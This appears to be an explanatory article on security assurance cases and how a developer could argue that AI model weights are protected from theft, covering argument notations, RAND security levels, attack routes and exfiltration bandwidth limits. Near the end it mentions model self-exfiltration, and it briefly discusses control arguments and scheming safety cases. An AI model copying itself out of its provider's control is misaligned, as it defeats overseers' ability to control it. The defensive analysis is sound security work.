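# Security assurance cases for AI model weights

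## What is a security assurance case?

A security assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is adequately protected against attack. Engineers took the method from safety work, where the operators of oil platforms, railways and nuclear plants have long had to argue in writing that their installations are safe enough to run. Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have proposed similar arguments for advanced AI, and such an argument may have to show that nobody will steal the model.

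A thief would take the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that are set by training and turn an input into an output. The weights are stored in files that anyone who gets far enough into the developer's systems can copy. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can screen requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't get the copy back. The thief can run the model on other hardware and, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, train it a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

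In a security assurance case, a developer must state exactly what it claims, present its evidence, and explain how the evidence supports the claim. A developer that says its weights are safe from theft could use one to show a regulator or customer why they should believe it. This is more demanding than listing precautions or pointing out that no theft has come to light.

### From safety cases to security cases

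*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a run of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until then, regulators had mostly prescribed codes, and an operator who met the code could call the plant safe. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) points out that the companies behind Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash had safety standards and knew about safety concerns, but had failed to demonstrate that they had thought safety through systematically. The rules that followed made operators responsible for demonstrating this.

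In his 1998 University of York doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, Tim Kelly defined the purpose of a safety case as communicating a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The words "acceptably" and "context" are important for security too. Nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the argument has to refer to some notion of tolerable risk. It also has to specify a context because almost anything, including Kelly's example of a house brick, is dangerous if people use it in the wrong way.

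Engineers later applied the same form of argument to other properties, and "assurance case" became the general name, with safety cases and security cases as two varieties. An international working group held workshops on security cases from 2004 onwards. The standard introduction, *Arguing Security* (Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock, 2007, updated 2008), sets out a method and a worked example. It was produced at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. The British consultancy Adelard has since worked on bringing security into safety cases. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, now requires a security case, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023).

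### Breaking a claim into smaller claims

The SEI method starts with a top-level claim. A claim must be either true or false, so the instruction "run static analysis tool Z" does not qualify. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the claim "System X is acceptably secure" to "System X is secure", which leaves no room for weighing costs against risks, and to "System X is acceptably secure through the use of a virtual private network", which combines the goal with the means of achieving it. Similarly, in a case about weights, "we encrypt our weights" would belong lower down, as part of the support for the top-level claim.

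No test or document could directly support such a broad claim. The author therefore splits it into subclaims, and keeps splitting them until the step from each lowest claim to a piece of evidence is small enough for a reader to check. When the author is unsure whether a step is obvious, the SEI advises including too many steps rather than too few.

The article's example is about buffer overflows, a common coding defect in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. The extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program. The argument is as follows.

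1. The top claim is that the system is acceptably secure. A note beside it refers to a document that defines "acceptably", for example by citing the privacy rules that apply to the system.
2. The authors divide the claim by the stages of the software's life. Four subclaims cover defects in requirements, design, coding and operation. They develop only the coding branch and mark the other three as unfinished.
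3. Within coding they take up one defect, buffer overflow, and argue from prevention and detection. Prevention rests on training: the programmers learned how to avoid the defect.
4. Detection rests on three subclaims. Experienced programmers reviewed the code and found no overflow. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, found none either. Testers fed the program invalid inputs and it rejected them or handled them properly.
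5. The claim about the tool needs one more split, since such tools raise false alarms. One subclaim is that the tool reported no definite defects, and the other is that every warning turned out to be harmless. The evidence is the tool's output and a written explanation of each warning.

According to the paper, further information could still show that the case's claim is wrong, and how much confidence the claim deserves depends on how convincing a reviewer finds the evidence and reasoning. For serious defects, the paper recommends using two or all three of the detection methods where one might otherwise be enough.

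The most important step in the argument is near the top, where the diagram implies that the system is acceptably secure if all four life-cycle subclaims hold. A reviewer can reasonably ask whether those four headings cover everything. In a case about model weights, bribery of an employee would have to come under "operation", and an author who thought of operation as patches and backups could easily leave bribery out.

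Goodenough and colleagues recommend starting the case while the system is still being designed, because evidence that nobody collected during development may be impossible to collect later. They also say the owner should revise the case whenever the system changes.

### Evidence

*Evidence of Assurance* (Weinstock and Lipson, 2013), a companion article first published in 2008, covers the bottom layer and compares a security case to a case in court. The jury is the people with a stake in the system, or experts and regulators acting for them, and someone has to explain to them what the exhibits prove. The strength of an exhibit also depends on the claim. A partial fingerprint at the crime scene that matches the suspect with 85% probability is worth more than a full print found ten miles away that matches with 99% probability. Unlike in a criminal trial, the developer bears the burden of proof,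 because software is "guilty until proven innocent", as a National Research Council report quoted in the article puts it.

For each of seven kinds of evidence, the two authors then write down the claim it might support and what a reader would have to assume.

| Evidence | Claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every programmer on a module holds a secure-coding certificate | The module has none of the common defects that lead to vulnerabilities | The course teaches enough, and the programmers applied it to this code |
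| A requirements document from a structured nine-step process | The requirements reflect the stakeholders' main security concerns | The process is sound and the participants were competent |
| Output of a model checker, a tool that verifies properties of a formal model | A component has a given security property | The formal model matches reality |
| Records showing that a team built a component to a security standard | The component has the desired security properties | The standard embodies practice that works |
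| Results of real test attacks of one type | The system is secure against that type of attack | The tests exercise the code adequately |
| Results of a simulated attack | The system is secure against that type of attack | The simulation resembles the system |
| Vulnerability reports that halved in each of two years, after a process improvement effort | Security is improving | Similar efforts have worked elsewhere in the industry |

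The third column is the most useful for a sceptical reader. Weinstock and Lipson concede that the coding certificates would not convince any reasonable reviewer on their own, and they suggest adding code reviews, scans and formal proofs so that the weaknesses of each matter less. They are more critical of a clean record, the evidence organisations most like to cite. An absence of known incidents may mean that the system is robust, that it cannot detect attacks, or that nobody has attacked it yet. This problem is worse for model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

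### Two ways of drawing the argument

An author can write a case as plain prose, but long arguments in prose are hard to follow, and most practitioners use a diagram. The SEI example uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of a University of York project in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements:

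- a goal, drawn as a rectangle, which contains a claim
- a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, which describes how a goal's subgoals support it
- a solution, drawn as a circle, which refers to an item of evidence
- a context, drawn as a box with rounded sides, which defines a term or limits the scope of a claim
- an assumption, drawn as an oval marked A, which is a statement the author deliberately leaves without support
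- a justification, drawn as an oval marked J, which gives the reason for choosing a claim or a strategy.

Lines with solid arrowheads lead from a goal down to its support, and lines with hollow arrowheads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A context or an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies to that element alone. A small hollow diamond marks a branch that the author has not yet developed. Loops are forbidden, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

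Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a notation with three elements. A claim is a statement that someone can assess as true or false, evidence is a reference to the supporting material, and an argument describes how the evidence supports the claim. An author can omit the argument when this link is obvious to the intended readers, though Adelard recommends including it.

CAE's layout comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who proposed a general scheme for everyday reasoning in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In this scheme, the grounds are the particular facts offered for a claim, the warrant is the general rule that permits the step from grounds to claim, and the backing is the reason to trust that rule. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, equates CAE's evidence with Toulmin's grounds and its argument with the warrant and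 backing combined. GSN's designers also drew on Toulmin.

A small example shows how the notations differ. Take the claim that only authorised staff can read a certain file, F, on a server, S. In GSN, with indentation in place of arrows, the case might look like this:

```
Goal G1: Only authorised staff can read file F.
   Context C1: "Authorised staff" means the people on access list L.
   Assumption A1: No copy of F exists outside server S.
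   Strategy S1: Argument over each route to the contents of F
      Justification J1: A design review found two routes on server S,
                        logging in and removing the disk.
      Goal G2: Nobody outside list L can log in to server S.
         Solution Sn1: Permissions table and login test results
      Goal G3: Nobody outside list L can read F from a removed disk.
         Solution Sn2: Disk encryption audit
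```

And in CAE:

```
Claim 1: Only authorised staff (the people on list L) can read file F.
   Argument: A reader must log in to server S, remove its disk or find
             another copy. A design review found no further route.
      Claim 2: Nobody outside list L can log in to server S.
         Argument: The server admits only accounts in its permissions
                   table, and only people on list L use those accounts.
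         Evidence: Permissions table and login test results
      Claim 3: Nobody outside list L can read F from a removed disk.
         Evidence: Disk encryption audit
      Claim 4: No copy of F exists outside server S.
         (no support)
```

The GSN version shows the assumption about copies in its own shape, so a reviewer will see it at once and can ask about backups. In the CAE version, the same statement appears as another claim, and the reviewer has to notice that nothing supports it. *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) treats any claim made without justification as an assumption.

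CAE is better at exposing the flaw in the login argument. The permissions table and the tests cover only accounts, so to support a claim about people, CAE requires the author to write under Claim 2 that only people on the list use the accounts. That is false as soon as someone steals a password. In core GSN, a strategy can lead only to further goals, not directly to evidence, so the step from Sn1 to G2 stays unwritten unless the author adds another goal or a justification. Neither notation catches the mistake automatically, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that it is true.

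Whether the stolen password matters depends on who wants the file. A curious colleague will probably give up at the login screen, but a foreign intelligence service will not. A threat model describes who might attack, with what resources, by what routes and for what purpose. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a full security case should include, or at least start from, an analysis of the threats and of the harm a successful attack would do. In GSN, the threat model fits naturally as a context attached to the top goal, because "acceptably secure" has no definite meaning until the reader knows which attackers the case considers.

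A threat model is also a set of assumptions about how other people will behave, and those assumptions may be wrong. Weinstock and Lipson illustrate this with the scene in *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in which Indiana Jones shoots a swordsman whose defence was adequate only for the sword fight he expected.

### Cases and checklists

Most organisations describe their security with a checklist of controls, often taken from a published standard. The checklist records what the organisation did, but a security assurance case must also explain why that was enough. *Assurance Cases*, an SEI tutorial (Weinstock, 2008), lists confusing "What we did" with the reasons it makes a system safe or secure as a common problem in assurance work. According to the tutorial, people who take a standards-based approach reason that good processes tend to yield good products, and that their product is therefore secure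 enough because it was built with good processes.

Inferring safety from compliance with rules is sometimes sound. Kelly observes that a prescriptive requirement is part of a safety argument that the regulator worked out beforehand. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Justification Frameworks*, think the rule-based approach works well in stable environments, where people have had time to learn which practices bring adequate safety. Its weakness is that compliance does not always give direct evidence that the system behaves as it should. Nobody has decades of experience in guarding model weights. A developer could truthfully report that it encrypts its stored weights, requires two-factor login, logs every access and hires testers to attack the network, even though a single engineer could decrypt the files and carry them out. The question of whether one person can do this would arise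 only when somebody tried to argue from those four controls that the weights are safe.

An assurance case can still include checklists. Goodenough and colleagues treat the result of a formal certification as evidence. The case can then include an argument about how much that evidence is worth, for instance that an outside certifier's verdict counts for more than the vendor's own. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost no explanation of how the analysis related to the safety objectives, and concluded that a document titled "Safety Case" may not actually be one.

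A real case takes much more work than a checklist. Goodenough and colleagues expected fewer late repairs and fewer breaches to make up for the effort, but admitted that no one had yet gathered hard evidence for this. The drawbacks Weinstock listed for GSN included unclear costs and benefits, doubts about whether it scales to large systems, and a lack of worked examples outside safety.

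## Why is security harder to argue than safety?

Safety cases mostly deal with accidents, such as a worn bearing or a nurse entering the wrong dose. Security cases deal with attackers, who choose where and when to strike and can change their plans once they have seen the defences. *From Safety Cases to Security Cases* (Hawkins, Alexander and Kelly, 2017) acknowledges that the two fields differ in ways that affect how people should write a case, but considers these differences surmountable. Few organisations had written security cases by then, though the paper points to existing guidance and some promising experiments.

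An attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose a program mishandles one input in a billion. Ordinary users may never send that input, so a safety engineer could reasonably treat the fault as rare. An attacker who discovers it will send it on purpose, every time. Backup defences have a similar problem. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts, and fail independently, both fail together about once in ten thousand. But if one administrator's password opens both, the second barrier adds nothing against a thief who has it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, expect security considerations to challenge the independence of safety barriers for reasons like this.

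Threats also change after the author has finished the case. Engineers can measure how fast a bearing wears and plan to replace it, but a defence against attack can become ineffective in a day because somebody has published a way round it, even if the system hasn't changed. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may greatly affect how long equipment can stay in service.

Past failure rates are also less useful in security. A manufacturer with thousands of pumps in hospitals can count breakdowns and expect a similar rate next year, as long as hospitals keep using the pumps the same way. Successful attacks are rarer and less alike. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) describes the attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, in which intruders disconnected 30 substations and cut off about 80,000 customers. It was the third publicly known case of a targeted intrusion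 causing an outage or physical damage. Nobody could work out a useful annual rate from three incidents, each planned for a particular target.

There are still reasons to agree with Hawkins and colleagues that the problem is manageable. *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* (Hong Fong and Wheeler, 2018) describes both security and safety as negative properties, meaning that the system must never do a certain thing. A test can show only that the system did not do it in one situation. Safety engineers already face this difficulty, so they have practice in arguing that something will not happen.

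Netkachova and Bloomfield also suggest a partial substitute for failure rates. The person making the case specifies what kinds of attack to expect and how often, simulates them on a model of the system, and then argues that both the model and the simulated attacks are realistic. Arguing that they are realistic is the hard step, and it is just as necessary when a simulation is used as evidence that a system is insecure. In 2013 a speaker at a security conference took control of a simulated airliner by radio and claimed that an Android phone could hijack a real one. According to Netkachova and Bloomfield, a proper analysis would show that the simulation was unrealistic and that the attack would fail on certified flight systems.

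### Adding an attacker to a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an insecure system is also unsafe, since an attacker could make it cause harm. They tested what this means for an existing safety case by going claim by claim through the outline of one for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump (which feeds drugs into a patient).

The original case starts from the claim that the installed device delivers its service acceptably. It then considers the present and the future separately. For the present, the argument works back from the device in use, through its configuration and the users' training, to the device as purchased and finally to the sample that somebody evaluated. These are the main changes once the authors consider attack:

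| Claim in the safety case | What changes |
|---|---|
| The installed device delivers its service | The case needs an explicit threat model, a new claim about confidentiality, and another that the device does not help attackers, whether against itself or others |
| It will go on doing so | The claim must cover malicious events as well as component failures, and defences that weaken over time |
| The configuration is right | The wording stays, but the support must cover who can reach the configuration tools and who checks their work |
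| Users have adequate training | The wording stays, but training must include security awareness |
| The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one | The wording stays, but the claim matters much more, because someone might tamper with the device on the way |
| The device has the required safety properties | The claim expands to security properties, which may conflict with reliability and availability |
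| The developer has dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | The claim expands from the product to its whole life cycle and to the organisations involved |

The vulnerabilities row shows how large the change can be. Safety standards already require developers to justify their trust in software tools, since a faulty tool might miss a defect. For security, developers must also consider that an attacker may have made the tool insert harmful code or hide what it finds. Evidence that would be good enough if the only concern were honest mistakes must now be protected from tampering.

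Some conflicts between safety and security are hard to avoid. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that engineers design many systems in rail transport and power plants to stop when something goes wrong. Stopping is usually the safe response, but this design lets an attacker disable the system fairly easily. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect that it will be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test for safety risks.

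Their infusion pump is a simplified outline, so the exercise shows which claims need work but not whether anyone could support them all. Confidentiality is the main issue in a case about stolen model weights, but only an addition to the pump's case, which is about something else.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of an argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, distinguish three kinds. The earlier claim that only authorised staff can read file F can illustrate them:

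- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself: a former employee can still log in.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the permissions table is out of date.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim: the table is correct, but an outsider is using a stolen password.

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by finding doubts about it and removing them. It draws on Francis Bacon's idea that a hypothesis becomes more credible as people rule out the ways it could be wrong. On this view, a successful test supports the claim only once the author can say which doubt it removes.

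*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) uses a worked example about the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. The paper lists six doubts about this evidence.

1. The reviewers may have looked at an outdated design.
2. The review process may have been poor.
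3. The logs may be inaccurate.
4. There may have been too few trials to bring out every ambiguity.
5. The users in the trials may have been untypical.
6. The conditions of use may have been untypical.

In the example, the first four doubts have been eliminated and the last two remain. The paper writes the resulting confidence as 4|6, read "four out of six", which is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true. It focuses mainly on the two remaining doubts, because a reader can decide whether they deserve more work. In a security case those two would be particularly worrying, since an attacker is an unusual user who creates unusual conditions.

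The count of removed doubts is a poor basis for comparing cases. An author who thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores 3|3, while a more careful author who removes 18 out of 20 appears to have left work unfinished. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) says that an eliminative argument identifies all sources of doubt, but the 2012 report had already conceded that nobody can find them all. The report compares this to hazard analysis, which also stops at what is reasonable and practicable. The concession matters more for security, because an attacker is looking for the doubts that the author missed.

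At least one company has used the technique commercially. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical devices, prepared assurance cases for its product in most years from 2010 to 2016 and switched to the eliminative method for its 2018 safety certification. The company's impression, which concerns safety rather than security, is that the method produces a more honest case because it lets people question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

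### How doubt accumulates

Reviewers often prefer to think in percentages, and simple arithmetic shows how small doubts add up. Suppose a top claim needs five subclaims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. Confidence in all five depends on how the doubts relate to one another:

```
Doubts are independent:     0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77
Doubts never overlap:       1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75
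Doubts always coincide:     0.95
```

The last two lines are the limits on confidence that all five subclaims are true. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the five separate chances, 25%, so confidence in all five is at least 75%. It is at most 95%, the confidence in each subclaim alone. The upper limit would apply if, for example, all five relied on the same threat model and would fail only if that model were wrong.

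Confidence is lower for larger arguments, falling to about 36% for 20 independent subclaims at 95% each. To be 95% confident that five independent subclaims are all true, the reviewer would need about 99% confidence in each. These figures also assume that the subclaims, if true, are enough to establish the top claim. If the reviewer is only 95% sure of that step, and this doubt is also independent, the 77% for five subclaims at 95% each falls to about 74%.

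An author can often recover some confidence in a claim by supporting it in two separate ways, such as with a proof and with test results. But Goodenough and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Littlewood and Wright in which the second line of argument sometimes reduced confidence, because it cast doubt on parts of the first.

Confidence that a claim is true is also different from the chance that an attack succeeds. For example, a reviewer might be 77% confident that a certain attacker has at most a 1% chance of stealing file F this year. This doesn't mean the reviewer puts the chance of theft at 23%, because if the claim is false, the true chance might be 2% or close to 100%. In the worst case, the reviewer's overall estimate is 0.77 × 1% + 0.23 × 100%, or about 24%, but it could also be below 1%.

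### Does writing a case make a system more secure?

The most direct test would compare how often attackers get into systems with security cases and into similar systems without them. None of the studies described here did this. They mostly deal with whether people can apply the method and whether it exposes gaps in an argument.

Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, conducted a systematic review of the academic literature. They searched three databases in January 2019, screened 8,440 results, and kept 51 papers. Of these, 36 included some form of validation:

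| Type of validation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Worked illustration in a research setting | 21 |
| Case study in an industrial setting | 11 |
| Experiment | 3 |
| Observation during a design project | 1 |

In 31 of the 36 papers, the authors validated their own work, and only five used third parties. The review counted as validation any process that confirmed that a proposal was applicable, so a paper could qualify without showing that anyone's system had become harder to attack.

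Mohamad and colleagues found much more advice about arguments than about evidence. Only four of the 26 approaches they identified focused on evidence, and five of the 16 that claimed to cover a complete case gave no examples of evidence. They concluded that research on security cases was less mature than research on safety cases and offered little concrete help to people who had to build and maintain a case.

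The idea that writing out an argument exposes its gaps has better support. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) examined the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The standard lists what developers must supply and what evaluators must check, but leaves much of the reasoning implicit. Graydon turned these requirements into a diagram, with the top claim that the product's countermeasures are sufficient to minimise risk to assets, and then looked for weak steps. He noted 173 issues. After rereading the standard he dropped 52, most of which came from his own reconstruction, leaving 121. Sixty of these involved missing or inadequate evidence, 28 involved misleading or inadequate explanation, and most of the other 33 involved vagueness.

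At the higher levels of evaluation, the developer must supply source code detailed enough to generate the product. But the standard does not demand complete evidence that the product delivered to customers came from that code, a gap that would interest any attacker. If the product came from different code, the customer learns nothing about it from the code reviews. Another gap is that developers may choose their own set of assurance requirements and write a rationale for the choice. Under the standard's companion manual, evaluators must accept any rationale that has no obvious inconsistencies with the rest of the document.

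The Common Criteria had already gone through several rounds of review and revision, so it is impressive that one person found this much in several weeks. However, Graydon was not a security specialist, and he and Kelly admit they have no objective measure of how serious an issue is. They studied only the standard, not any product's evaluation, so the 121 issues do not show that certified products are insecure.

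Complete security cases are rarely public, but in 2018 Wheeler published one for a real web application that manages a "best practices" badge for software projects. Hong Fong and Wheeler use it as their worked example. The top claim is that the system is "adequately secure against moderate threats". Below it, one branch is the argument that the developers have identified and met the security requirements, and another is the argument that they attended to security throughout the software's life.

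The case is most convincing in its details. One claim is that only a user and the administrators can see that user's email address. Wheeler lists every place where the software could reveal an address: outgoing emails, user pages, a page of reminders, and the password-reset form. He explains what prevents a leak in each place, and for several he names the automated tests that check it. He gives a search command that reviewers can use to check the list against the code. The software also encrypts the stored addresses in case someone gets hold of the database.

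A sceptical reader can still find an undercutting defeater, because the command finds only code that refers to the address in the expected form and could miss a line that reaches the same data under another name. Because Wheeler spelled out the method, an outsider can raise this objection and the developers can look into it. The example also considers only moderate threats, which limits what it proves. Hong Fong and Wheeler say that a system that must withstand attacks by a nation state would need much more, and that having a case does not guarantee adequate security.

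More recent work has added structure and guidance but has not settled whether assurance cases improve security. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which Graydon examined 20 studies that proposed writing assurance arguments in formal logic. Most of those studies speculated about the benefits without offering concrete proof. *Security Informed Safety* (SISWG, 2025) provides a framework for arguing safety and security together over a system's lifetime, and notes that little guidance still existed on how to structure such an argument.

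## What would an argument that model weights are secure have to show?

The first proposals for AI safety cases mostly dealt with what a model might do, rather than who might steal it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. For them, a safety case is a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, for instance that the chance is below 0.1% over the period of use. They propose six steps:

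1. Define the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the models, and the proposed deployment.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the weights leaving the server.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, such as that the weights are secure from human actors.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, for example a model together with the filter that monitors its outputs.
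5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

They describe four types of argument for the later steps. An inability argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A control argument is that restrictions would stop it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Theft would undermine most of these, since a thief can remove the restrictions and retrain the model. Only inability arguments should still hold, because they already cover a model that runs without restrictions and that someone has trained further.

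In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. It thought full cases were not yet possible for such models, because every method of measuring or reducing the risks rested on unsolved research problems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which some AISI staff helped write, uses CAE notation to show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It splits that claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the template made tests of a model's capabilities a central part of the argument because nobody can yet prove how such an opaque system will behave.

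Safety cases for AI often assume that the model weights are secure, but an assumption this large needs its own supporting argument. For example, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer has secured the system against tampering and theft, and refers readers elsewhere for how to do it.

### Naming the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, which a developer can use to name an attacker in its top claim.

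| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | How firmly RAND words it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Can likely thwart them |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target | Can likely thwart most |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Can likely thwart them |
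| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which can each run more than 100 a year | Can likely thwart most |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most |

The wording of SL5 is much weaker than that of the other levels because it concerns what somebody could plausibly claim. A developer might meet the definition without showing that an attack would probably fail. A security case should claim that an attack would probably fail and let reviewers decide whether the evidence supports this. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

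RAND also lists measures for each level but says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So a developer's report that it has all the SL4 measures in place does not show that they would work.

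### An illustrative case

The outline below is an invented example, not a case that any developer has published.

```
Claim 0: The weights of model M are protected against attacker
         class A for period T.
   Context: "Protected" means that the chance of A obtaining a
            usable copy during T is below a stated limit.
   Argument: A must use at least one of five routes.
      Claim 1: A cannot obtain a copy through the network.
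      Claim 2: A cannot obtain a copy through insiders.
      Claim 3: A cannot obtain a copy through physical access.
      Claim 4: A cannot obtain a copy through the supply chain.
      Claim 5: A cannot obtain a copy through the model's outputs.
      Claim 6: There is no other route, and A cannot succeed by
               combining these five.
```

The author has to define A, T and "usable copy" before anyone can assess the claim. The period T matters because attackers can try again. If each operation has a 1% chance of success, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds. T should also last as long as the weights are worth stealing.

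A security level alone may not define A precisely enough. RAND mostly considers foreign states that work in secret, and warns that weights are much harder to protect when a developer's own government is willing to use its powers against the developer. The definition must also specify whether the model itself counts as an attacker. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for AI providers requires measures against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the provider's control.

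Each of the first five claims needs different evidence. The last column groups RAND's 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) by the five routes.

| Route | Evidence the claim needs | RAND's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Network | An inventory of every copy, reviews of all software that can read the weights, and attempts by outside testers to copy them | 17 |
| Insiders | A list of everyone who can read the weights, tests showing that nobody can copy them alone, and records of staff vetting | 5 |
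| Physical access | Entry logs, searches for unauthorised devices, checks for signals escaping the building, and staged break-ins | 10 |
| Supply chain | Inventories of suppliers and components, and inspections for tampering | 4 |
| Model outputs | Records of limits on customers' use, and a measured bound on how much information about the weights replies can carry | 2 |

The evidence has to match the capabilities of the attacker the argument covers. Two weeks of failed attempts by a small testing firm are weak evidence that a system would withstand an intelligence agency that can spend years attacking it. For SL3, RAND recommends testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. For SL4, it recommends that the team also have experience dealing with intelligence agencies.

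The insider claim is particularly contentious. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Strong evidence that one route is secure cannot make up for weak evidence about another. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of five claims may be only 75% confident in all of them, as calculated earlier.

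### Is the list of routes complete?

All 38 vectors fit somewhere in the table, which is some evidence that the five routes cover the known attacks. The sorting takes some judgement, because the three vectors in RAND's category for unusual ways of reaching data or networks could go under either network or physical access. RAND also calls its list "not exhaustive" and assumes that there are vectors security experts don't yet know about. The list therefore supports only the claim that no well-known route is missing.

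Attackers can also combine routes, and a case that examines each route separately could easily miss these combinations. For example, an employee might help an outsider enter the building, where the outsider could get to a machine that the network team had assumed was inaccessible. RAND leaves such combinations out of its feasibility scores, although its experts considered them when recommending measures.

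It may be better to argue from how the weights could get out than from how attackers could get in. However attackers get in, they must send a copy over a connection, carry it out on an object, pick it up from an unintended signal, or reconstruct the model from its replies. This list is shorter than a list of possible attacks, and a developer can limit some of these exits without predicting how anyone will break in. The size of the weights makes limiting them easier, since RAND estimates that leading models take up terabytes.

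### One exit in numbers

Suppose that the only copy of a 1-terabyte model is in an enclosure with one outgoing link, and that hardware limits the link to 1 megabit per second. A thief who used the whole link would need about three months:

```
1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits
Time       = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second
           = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

Compressed fourfold:
Time       = 2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second
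           = 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days
```

This supports the claim that nobody can send out the file over that link in less than 23 days, with several possible defeaters:

- The thief may compress the file further or accept a less accurate copy.
- A second link or a forgotten backup may exist.
- Someone may be able to raise the limit.
- An insider may carry out a drive.
- The thief may be willing to wait 23 days.

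To deal with the last of these, the case must also claim that staff would notice the transfer and stop it in time. Evidence could come from exercises in which testers send data out slowly while the developer measures how long its staff take to react. However, RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but Weinstock and Lipson warned about this kind of clean record.

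The developer could instead make the limit so low that detection hardly matters. For the compressed file to take two years to send, the developer would have to restrict the link to about 32 kilobits per second, or roughly 4,000 characters of text a second. That might be enough for a small research group, but a popular service needs far more. Even the original limit of 1 megabit per second allows only about 11 gigabytes a day, and companies that serve models to the public often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day.

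RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, which view is right seems to depend largely on how much the model has to send out.

### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, SL5 is meant to stop operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with state support and a budget of up to $1 billion.

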